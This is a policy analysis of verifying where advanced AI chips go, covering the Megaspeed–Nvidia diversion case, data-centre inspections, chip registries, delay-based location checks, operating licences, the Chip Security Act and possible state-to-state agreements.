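Deliveries also continued. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. They would fill about 244 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Nvidia says its block has stayed in place since June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements. The November imports look far too large to be spare parts.

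A more likely explanation is that server makers kept supplying Megaspeed. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. A server maker that didn't know about the block would have had no reason to cancel an order.

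On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it took export-control law seriously and had cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Five days later, the joint statement confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of the company, but announced no charges.

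Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added a new detail when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Huang gave this as the reason Teter put the company on the no-sell list, and said he had learned it only that week. The boxes were at a data centre, according to *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026). Huang didn't mention them in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

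Huang said a customer stopped Nvidia's staff from looking in some boxes in July 2025, while Teter said this happened in October. If Huang is right, it happened at least three months before Nvidia assured Bloomberg that everything was in place. It isn't clear whether anyone has opened the boxes since.

Huang also told the senators that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai (partial transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (*Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

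### Machines in boxes

Inspectors who visit a working data centre can get good evidence about the machines that are running. They can ask each accelerator for a signed reply and compare the site's electricity use with the number of chips. The 17,544 GB300s, for example, would draw more than 30 megawatts at full load, which would be obvious from the electricity bills. Neither method works for servers packed in cartons.

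Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep servers in boxes, such as a data centre that is still waiting for its power connection. But the chips lose value while they sit unused. At $34,000 each, 50,000 chips are worth $1.7 billion, and if they lose that value evenly over five years, the owner loses nearly $1 million a day. A large stock that stays in boxes for months therefore deserves an explanation, even if every box is full.

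Inspectors can check a stock of 50,000 chips with little work by opening a random sample of servers. At eight chips per server, the stock would fill 6,250 servers. If a tenth of the servers contained dummy chips, inspectors who opened 30 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. A two-person team spending half an hour on each server could inspect all 30 in two days.

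Because the check is so cheap, an owner who refuses it should arouse suspicion. Suppose that one buyer in ten is diverting chips, and that 80 per cent of diverters would refuse to open boxes but only 5 per cent of honest buyers would. The chance that a buyer who refuses is a diverter is then

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64 per cent.

These figures are guesses. An honest owner might refuse because the boxes belong to a customer, so a refusal doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a good reason to hold further deliveries until someone opens the boxes.

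Stock in other buildings is harder to check. If inspectors find a shortfall on Monday and the owner sends them to another warehouse on Thursday, the owner has had three days to fill that warehouse and may have used boxes the inspectors already counted. Inspectors can avoid counting the same machines twice by recording each machine's identity or by sending teams to all the sites on the same day. Nvidia's statement that it found the missing hardware in more warehouses would be much stronger evidence if the company had published the number of chips and confirmed that none had appeared in an earlier count.

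### How much warning to give

A host with two hours' warning of an inspection can lock a door or hide some papers. With a day, the host can bring servers by lorry from Kuala Lumpur to Johor, where many of Malaysia's data centres are. Two weeks might be enough to fill a warehouse with dummy servers, like the one described in the Super Micro indictment.

The IAEA has decades of experience with this problem. Under its standard agreements, it usually gives a day's or a week's notice of a routine inspection, depending on the material at the site, but it may make some with no notice. In the early 1980s, countries that enriched uranium in centrifuges agreed to a special arrangement for their centrifuge plants. Inspectors can arrive unannounced and must be able to enter the centrifuge halls within two hours. An operator who had rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium would struggle to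 put them back in that time. To protect the operators' secrets, the arrangement also limits unannounced visits to the halls to between four and 12 a year at a plant of modest size.

At some plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA combines short-notice inspections with a "mailbox", a secure computer to which the operator regularly submits records of what the plant holds. The operator can't alter these records later. Inspectors arrive at a random time and compare the latest entry with what is there. A data centre could similarly file a list every evening of where each server is, including boxed ones. To hide the sale of 100 servers, an owner would have to lie in the list before knowing whether anyone would check it.

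Random timing matters most when chips can come back. Suppose an owner lends servers to a secret project and inspectors come on the first day of every quarter. The owner can return the servers the night before and will never be caught. If inspectors instead come at random times, an average of *k* times a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during an absence of *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−*kt*).

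If inspectors visit at random times, on average four times a year, they have a 63 per cent chance of visiting at least once while chips are missing for three months. With an average of 12 visits a year, the chance is 95 per cent.

Smuggled chips rarely come back, so a company that has sold its servers to China will be missing them whenever an inspector arrives. Surprise inspections help mainly by leaving the company no time to set up replacements, and they don't help if it keeps dummy servers in the warehouse all year.

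A host that is cheating can benefit as much from delaying an inspection as from advance notice of it. For months in 2003, Iran put off the IAEA's requests to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop, and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still revealed particles of enriched uranium. Servers would leave no such trace in an emptied room, so an agreement on chip inspections would need a firm limit on how long a host can keep inspectors waiting.

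Surprise visits have drawbacks too. The technician who can start a liquid-cooled rack may not be on site, and foreign inspectors may need visas. If ministry officials have to accompany the inspectors, as in China, the host government will always know beforehand. A sensible programme would probably combine one announced count a year, when the staff and records are ready, with a few surprise visits to check that the machines are still there.

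### Who should do the checking

Ideally, an inspector would understand the hardware and have nothing to gain from a particular result. Such inspectors are hard to find. The costs below are rough estimates for checking a sample of machines at one site in Southeast Asia.

| Who checks | Knowledge of the hardware | Reason to be lenient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officer | Often limited | Diplomatic pressure | $5,000–10,000 |
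| Auditor whom the buyer or seller pays | Good, with the right engineers | Hopes for more work from the client | $15,000–30,000 |
| The seller's own staff | Very good | The company wants to keep selling | $5,000–15,000 |
| Anyone, by live video | Depends on who is watching | The same as for that person's visits | Under $1,000 |

Nvidia knows its chips better than any government does, but it earns money by selling more of them. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if a company couldn't locate up to 50 Blackwell chips. Fifty chips would be worth about $2.2 million at the price of Megaspeed's GB300 imports. A company with 136,000 chips may well lose track of a few, but the IAEA would investigate any missing item. The committee's majority also says that Teter sent Chinese companies, including Alibaba and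 ByteDance, BIS's draft security conditions for H200 sales and passed their edits back to the US government.

A personal connection can further compromise a seller's checks. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, from late 2024 to early 2026. His company was checking hers for much of that time. No public evidence shows that the relationship changed the result of a check, but an inspectorate with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have kept anyone in his position away from the case.

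Outside auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they inspect pays them. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

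BIS could copy this arrangement. Server makers or buyers would pay into a fund, and BIS would choose the auditor and recheck a few sites itself. A $30,000 audit visit would add 0.01 per cent to the cost of 1,000 servers worth $300,000 each, so cost isn't a serious objection.

Megaspeed's census follows the older model, because the company hired the law firm. A law firm may also have a duty to keep its client's secrets, including unfavourable results. The census could still be convincing if the firm started from the server makers' shipping records instead of Megaspeed's own list, gave investigators the identity of every chip and let them choose machines to recheck. The firm may also have to track machines as they move between sites, since Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, according to Stanciuc.

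Live video costs far less than a visit and needs almost no notice. An inspector in Washington could call the data centre and ask a technician to film the outside of the building, then walk to a particular rack without interrupting the video. The inspector could choose a server at random, watch the technician unplug its network cables, and then have the server sign a fresh random number. This would be hard to fake at a site the inspector had already visited. At an unfamiliar site, the inspector would struggle to confirm where the camera was, and the technician could keep the next room out of view.

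Remote checks also depend on the people on site. From late 2022 the US Defense Department let Ukrainian forces scan and report the serial numbers of sensitive American weapons in places that its own staff couldn't reach. In January 2024 the department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.69 billion of equipment that required them. Data centre operators have fewer reasons to miss a check than forces at war, so a missed video call should count as a failed check. Video seems most useful for extra checks between in-person visits.

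### Finding out who uses the chips

According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia struggles to identify the final users of rented computing power because "obviously they're not my customers". The data centre's operator can identify them more easily because it has to know whom to bill.

An inspector can start with the operator's contracts and invoices, which should show who rents the machines, how many each customer has and for how long. The inspector can then add up the chip-hours on the invoices and compare the total with what the site could have supplied. A large shortfall might mean that chips were idle, that the operator used them itself or that it left a customer out of its records.

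Finding out who controls each customer takes longer. Suppose four companies registered in Singapore each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre. On paper, none of the computing goes to China. But if all four belong to a parent company headquartered in Beijing, the group is renting 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the 12 million threshold in the November rule. Company registers, bank records and the names of the people who log in would be more useful to the inspector than the machines, which wouldn't show that the customers share a parent.

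A visit can also provide some evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing. A company training a large model usually keeps hundreds of chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between the servers. A company answering users' questions with a finished model often has busy and quiet hours. The operator's power and network records can help distinguish the two, but they won't show whether the model is for civilian or military use. The operator may not know either, because customers can encrypt their data and have good commercial reasons to do so.

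Network records can also mislead inspectors. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. Their employer had reportedly rented the servers through a Malaysian company with local directors. An inspector looking for large data transfers from China would have found little, but might have learned more from the data centre's visitor log.

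## Linking the checkpoint to mechanisms on the chip

A visit to a data centre shows where the machines are on one day. Each visit costs thousands of dollars, so inspectors would leave most sites unwatched for most of the year. Software on the chips could partly fill that gap by reporting regularly over the internet. But officials first need a reliable list of which chips should be reporting, and from where. A checkpoint is a good place to make that list, because the inspector there has the machine, its papers and its declared destination together.

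### Keeping a chip registry

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Registration at a checkpoint could work like this:

1. Before the goods leave, the maker sends the registry the identity and public key of every accelerator in the consignment.
2. The inspector picks some servers at random, switches them on and gets a reply from each accelerator, signed with its device key.
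3. The inspector compares the replies with the maker's list and the shipping papers.
4. The inspector connects each server to a test computer in the same building and confirms that its location function responds.
5. The registry records the buyer, the delivery address and a date by which the chips should first report from there.

The inspector doesn't have to switch on every server, because the maker's list already covers the whole consignment. A two-person team would take about 64 hours to test 59 servers out of 1,000, and would very probably find at least one false entry if 5 per cent of the entries were false.

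Storing the data would be easy. At one kilobyte per chip, a registry of 20 million chips would take up 20 gigabytes. If every chip reported once a day, the system would receive about 230 reports a second. Keeping the entries correct as chips change hands and break is harder.

| Event | New entry | Evidence | How an owner could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | New owner and address | Both companies confirm the sale, and the chips report from the new address | Sell to a shell company that soon closes |
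| Loss or theft | "Missing" | A police report | Report smuggled chips as stolen |
| Repair | The failed chip is "with the maker" and a new one takes its place | The maker's receipt and a signed reply from the replacement | Send back a different dead chip |
| Retirement | "Destroyed" | An inspector watches the destruction | Destroy an old chip under a working chip's identity |

A registry could discourage sales to shell companies by holding the seller responsible for the chips until they report from the buyer's site. If a company sold 100 servers to a shell company and their chips never reported, the seller would still have to account for them.

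The maker could refuse repairs and software support for missing chips, much as mobile networks block stolen phones. This would lower the chips' resale value but wouldn't stop them from running.

The registry would also help officers at other checkpoints. Suppose an officer in Kuala Lumpur opens a crate labelled "electronic components" and finds a server. The officer could look up the registered owner by serial number, and the entry might show that the server's accelerators had reported from a data centre in Johor the week before. The officer could then ask the owner why the server was leaving the country.

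### Measuring distance by reply time

Satellite signals are weak inside data centres, as well as easy to fake, so most proposals use reply times instead. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* can't be more than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *v* is the signal's speed. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres.

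The next table shows the shortest possible round trips from a landmark in Singapore, assuming straight lines and no processing time.

| Chip's location | Distance, km | At the speed of light, ms | In fibre, ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Hainan, southern China | 1,980 | 13.2 | 19.8 |
| Hong Kong | 2,580 | 17.2 | 25.8 |

A reply within 13 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and Hong Kong. The speed of light in fibre would allow a looser limit of 19 milliseconds, but a state could send signals faster through a chain of microwave towers. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, and financial traders have built such chains to beat fibre by a few milliseconds. A cautious inspector would use the 13-millisecond limit.

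An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't leave before the random number arrives. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor on a bad connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. The check is useful only if the rules put the burden of proof on the owner, so that a chip fails unless it replies quickly enough.

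A chip that is where it should be will sometimes reply slowly too, because cables take detours and networks get busy. Congestion varies from minute to minute, so the landmark can filter much of it out by sending many requests and keeping only the fastest reply. Placing landmarks near the data centres also helps. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above IAPS's figure for a basic software system, which is less than $1 million over several years. One million dollars would pay for about ten landmarks for four years, which might be enough for a few high-risk countries. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 42 eight-chip servers.

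### How accurate the checks are

Signing takes time, and the landmark can't easily separate that time from the signal's travel time. If a chip needs 50 milliseconds to produce a signature, a chip in the next room could seem to be up to 7,500 kilometres away.

The test at the checkpoint could help, because the inspector knows the chip is only a few metres away. If the fastest reply takes 0.8 milliseconds, nearly all of that is processing. If the chip later replies to a landmark in 2.8 milliseconds, subtracting 0.8 would reduce its maximum distance from 420 kilometres to 300. But this is safe only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster after the inspection, for instance by raising its clock speed.

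In 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a better method, which does the slow calculation outside the timed part. The chip first commits to a list of secret bits. The landmark then sends one random bit at a time, and the chip immediately combines each with the next secret bit and returns the result. Afterwards the chip signs a record of the exchange. A distant chip could reply early only by guessing the landmark's bits, and its chance of guessing 64 in a row is about 1 in 18 billion billion. However, the chip has to keep the secret bits from its owner, or a computer near the landmark could use them to reply in the chip's place.

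Little evidence is available from real accelerators. Transformer reports a successful demonstration that used rented Google servers as landmarks to locate Nvidia H100s, but gives no accuracy figure. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), citing another news site, says Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

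Researchers have tested the principle more thoroughly on ordinary internet servers. In the mid-2000s Bamba Gueye and colleagues located them from reply times, with a median error below 25 kilometres in western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. Those tests involved no attempt at deception, and in 2010 Phillipa Gill and colleagues showed that a computer could shift its estimated position by delaying its replies. An inspector should therefore rely on the maximum distance and ignore any estimated position.

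With an error of 32 kilometres, the check could still tell Malaysia from China, but it couldn't distinguish neighbouring data centres in Johor. Verifying which country a chip is in would also be difficult near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

### Stolen keys and relayed replies

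Timing largely defeats relayed replies. If a computer in Johor forwards the landmark's random number to an accelerator in Hong Kong, the reply can't reach Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds.

A stolen key is much more dangerous. Someone who extracts the device key can put it in a cheap computer in Johor, which will reply on time while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. As long as the real chip stays offline, the registry receives only one set of replies and shows nothing wrong.

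Whether smugglers would do this depends mainly on the cost per chip. If a laboratory charged $100,000 to extract one key, nobody would pay it to smuggle a $30,000 accelerator. But if a design flaw let software extract the key from every chip of one model, the cost would fall to almost nothing. The maker could stop trusting all the affected keys, but then honest owners' chips would also fail the check. An inspector who visited the site would discover the fraud, because there would be a cheap computer where the accelerator should be.

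### When a chip doesn't reply

A boxed or switched-off chip can't reply to a delay check. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks offer little information during shipping and storage, before installation. Smugglers usually move chips during those stages. They can send servers from a Malaysian warehouse to China without switching them on, then run them there without connecting to any landmark.

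The registry would still show that the chips had never reported, which could help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a buyer has received 1,000 servers, of which 900 have replied from the right area and 100 are supposedly still in boxes. If ten of the 1,000 were dummies, an inspector would have to check 259 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the 900 replies are trustworthy, any dummies must be among the other 100, and checking 26 of those gives the same chance. Unbroken seals on the boxes would also help.

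A chip's failure to report can't justify a visit on its own, however. If the registry covered one million chips and 2 per cent were offline for ordinary reasons in a given week, officials would have 20,000 missing reports to explain. Those chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, and BIS makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Officials would do better to start with large groups, such as a whole consignment that missed its first reporting date. Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with delay checks, then following up anything suspicious with a video call or a visit.

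### Chips that need a licence to run

A smuggler loses nothing when a chip fails to report. Offline licensing would change this by making the chip stop working, or slow down sharply, unless its owner regularly obtained a new authorisation. The owner could carry the authorisation to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

A licence would be a short message signed by a regulator or the chip's maker. It would contain the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use. The chip would check the signature with a public key stored inside it, confirm that the licence was new and meant for that chip, and add the allowance to a counter that ran down as the chip worked. A smuggler who bought a chip with a fresh licence would get 30 days of use from it, less than 2 per cent of a five-year working life.

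James Petrie, a computer security specialist who once wrote firmware at Intel, argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic version of such a mechanism to existing chips. The chip would have to reject unauthorised firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Based on Nvidia's public documents, Petrie thought the H100 had all three features. He acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat this version, though they might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

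A stronger version would need a redesigned chip. The counter would have to sit on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so that nobody could replace it or restore an old value. The licence check would have to control the computing circuits directly, because an attacker can otherwise make the firmware skip the check by disturbing the power supply at the right moment. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, and they wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use.

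Licensing could also shut down chips in data centres that follow the rules. If chips received 30-day licences on different dates and owners renewed them only at the last minute, a three-day breakdown at the licensing office would stop about a tenth of the chips. Renewing two weeks early would prevent that, but it would not protect owners if the office deliberately refused to renew.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed chips as a scientist, has pushed for this kind of control. In 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026).

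### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to becoming law is milder. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House with Foster and others. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chips to a destination of concern, such as China.

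Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be on the chip. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and gives these examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company that keeps control of them or another organisation the department considers reliable;
- location checks using landmark servers;
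- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips illegally.

The department could therefore comply by requiring audits alone. It could also vary the requirements by region and company, for instance by accepting statements from a large American cloud company while requiring both audits and location checks from a new reseller in Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, so a rule based only on audits would probably leave many sites unchecked.

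| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess and report on possible improvements |

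If the law took effect at the end of December 2026, exporters would see the proposed rules in late September 2027 and would have to follow the final ones about three months later. The original bill allowed 180 days in total. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 redraft, extended this to a year.

The reporting duty has become weaker. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August, would have required exporters with a licence or other authorisation to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The 2026 text says only that the final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted.

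The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a registry of each chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. Without that registry, an auditor could confirm that a warehouse held 500 chips but might not know that it should hold 600.

The text also leaves gaps that smugglers could use. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so someone could buy servers without a working mechanism from an American data centre and smuggle them out. The rule also appears not to cover chips already abroad until their owners re-export or transfer them. After giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis, the department could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

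The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would include the Act in a package of changes to their version of the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

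Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering the Act along with other chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. The two chambers still have to agree on a defence bill, so the final text could differ from Huizenga's.

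### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the Act. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking for a full technical review before Congress passed a law. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. According to Newsroom America, he told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster sponsors the bill, so his account of an unrecorded conversation isn't strong evidence by itself. But it fits Nvidia's earlier statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", as quoted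 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

It also fits Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia later introduced, in 2025. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses data from the servers and the time that messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

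That settles whether Nvidia can collect location data from many cooperative customers, but not whether the system would catch a customer who tried to cheat. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's signed replies work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out H100s and H200s, and that an attacker with enough resources could fake a chip's location. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. The 100,000 chips are only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

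The association is right that nobody has tested location checks at scale against determined smugglers. The bill's supporters reply that such a test can't happen until companies deploy the system widely. The Act partly avoids this problem, because the department could begin with audits and add location checks for high-risk buyers as evidence accumulated. Doubts about the software are not a reason to reject audits, which BIS and Nvidia already carry out.

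### Surveillance and new weaknesses

Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware that would have let officials read private messages. Supporters answer that a delay check reveals much less. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would not show what a customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where the chip was.

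That is true of the timing, but the registry would hold the exact address and the user's name. A Malaysian data centre might let a landmark in Singapore measure its distance but still object to giving the US government a list of its customers. Foreign buyers who distrusted American chips could also turn to Chinese ones, although Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei's were still far behind in quality and scale.

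The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new security weaknesses in the chips and the systems that depend on them. The Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about temperature and power use, so adding location would require little change. Both arguments depend on how the check is designed. An owner can usually switch off ordinary monitoring, but a location check that the owner could switch off would be useless against smuggling. The maker would have to add code that the owner can't remove, so any flaw in that code would affect every chip that runs it.

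The danger is fairly small if the code can only sign a random number, but much larger if it can stop the chip, because a hacker who took over the licensing system could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Foster's proposed operating licences would carry this larger risk. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or hardware changes for location checks.

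## Using checkpoints to verify an agreement between states

The Chip Security Act could make companies that export American chips show where those chips are, but getting China to disclose anything about the chips its own factories produce would take an agreement between governments. Inspectors would then be checking whether a state was complying instead of looking for smugglers.

A state can give inspectors far more help than a smuggler would. It can let foreign inspectors live next to a factory, and it can order companies to open their records and announce each shipment in advance. But it also employs the customs officers, so American inspectors would learn from a Shanghai customs stamp only what the Chinese government chose to declare. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with a stamp from Los Angeles.

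Exports are easier to verify than chips that a state makes and installs at home, for which it may hold the only record. If China reports sending 500 servers to Malaysia, for example, someone in Malaysia can count them.

### What the proposals consider ready

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that already exist. A checkpoint helps mainly with new chips.

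Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. In the version that needs no new technology, each country declares where its chips are, inspectors confirm a random sample, and cameras monitor the racks between visits. Countries could also move their chips into fewer buildings, leaving fewer sites to inspect. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let a country keep using its chips for permitted work if inspectors continuously verified their use on site.

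| Source | Ready now or soon | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registry, and counting and identifying chips on site: under a year | Tamper-evident seals and packaging: 1–5 years |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share or pool chips | Rules on what data centres compute: about five years of serious effort |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | The amount of computing power and its location | Checks built into chips: a few years |
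| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Billing records and rough power monitoring | Counters on the chip: 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |
| Avellar and Grunewald | On-site inspections, which they call "established" | Requests to send back randomly chosen chips, which they call "novel" |

The sources broadly agree that inspectors could soon count and identify chips, if governments let them in. Verifying what the chips compute is much harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts about hardware for this purpose, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

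The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people did much of the work. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the proposals and contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and he and Harack both joined the expert meeting behind the UN brief. The ratings are also judgements, since no two states have tried any of these measures on AI chips. Los Alamos's success in defeating seals is a reason to expect tamper evidence at the later end of the one-to-five-year range.

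### Chips that never pass a checkpoint

Even a perfect checkpoint at every port would miss all the chips installed before it opened. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, which would be roughly 10.7 million.

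An agreement would therefore have to begin with a declaration from each country. Those five companies could prepare most of the American declaration from their purchase records, and inspectors could compare it with the chipmakers' sales.

China's declaration would be harder to check. ChinaTalk estimated the country's stock of chips from the demand for computing, which requires a guess at what share of the chips is in use at any moment. Its central guess is 20 per cent, and changing that by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. An error of three or four points would shift it by about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

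A Chinese company might also leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, because declaring them could expose its suppliers to prosecution in the United States. The US government might have to promise not to use the declarations in court, which would be unpopular with the officials who had spent years pursuing those suppliers.

Chips that China makes for its own use cross no border, so border checkpoints would miss them. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market.

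Estimates of how many such chips exist vary widely. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) rates a 910C at about 0.6 of an H100, so the plan would amount to 360,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2 per cent of the world's stock, but 1,800 times the 200 H100s that could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in two years.

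Some Chinese chips may soon pass through foreign ports. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027, and the company has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei sells chips in Malaysia, an inspector in Kuala Lumpur would need Huawei's records and certificates as well as Nvidia's.

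### Counting at the factory

For chips that stay in the country where they are made, the checkpoint has to be at the factory gate. The United States and the Soviet Union used this kind of checkpoint for missiles near the end of the Cold War. From 1988, under a treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could measure and X-ray large containers as they left, but had no general right to enter the workshops.

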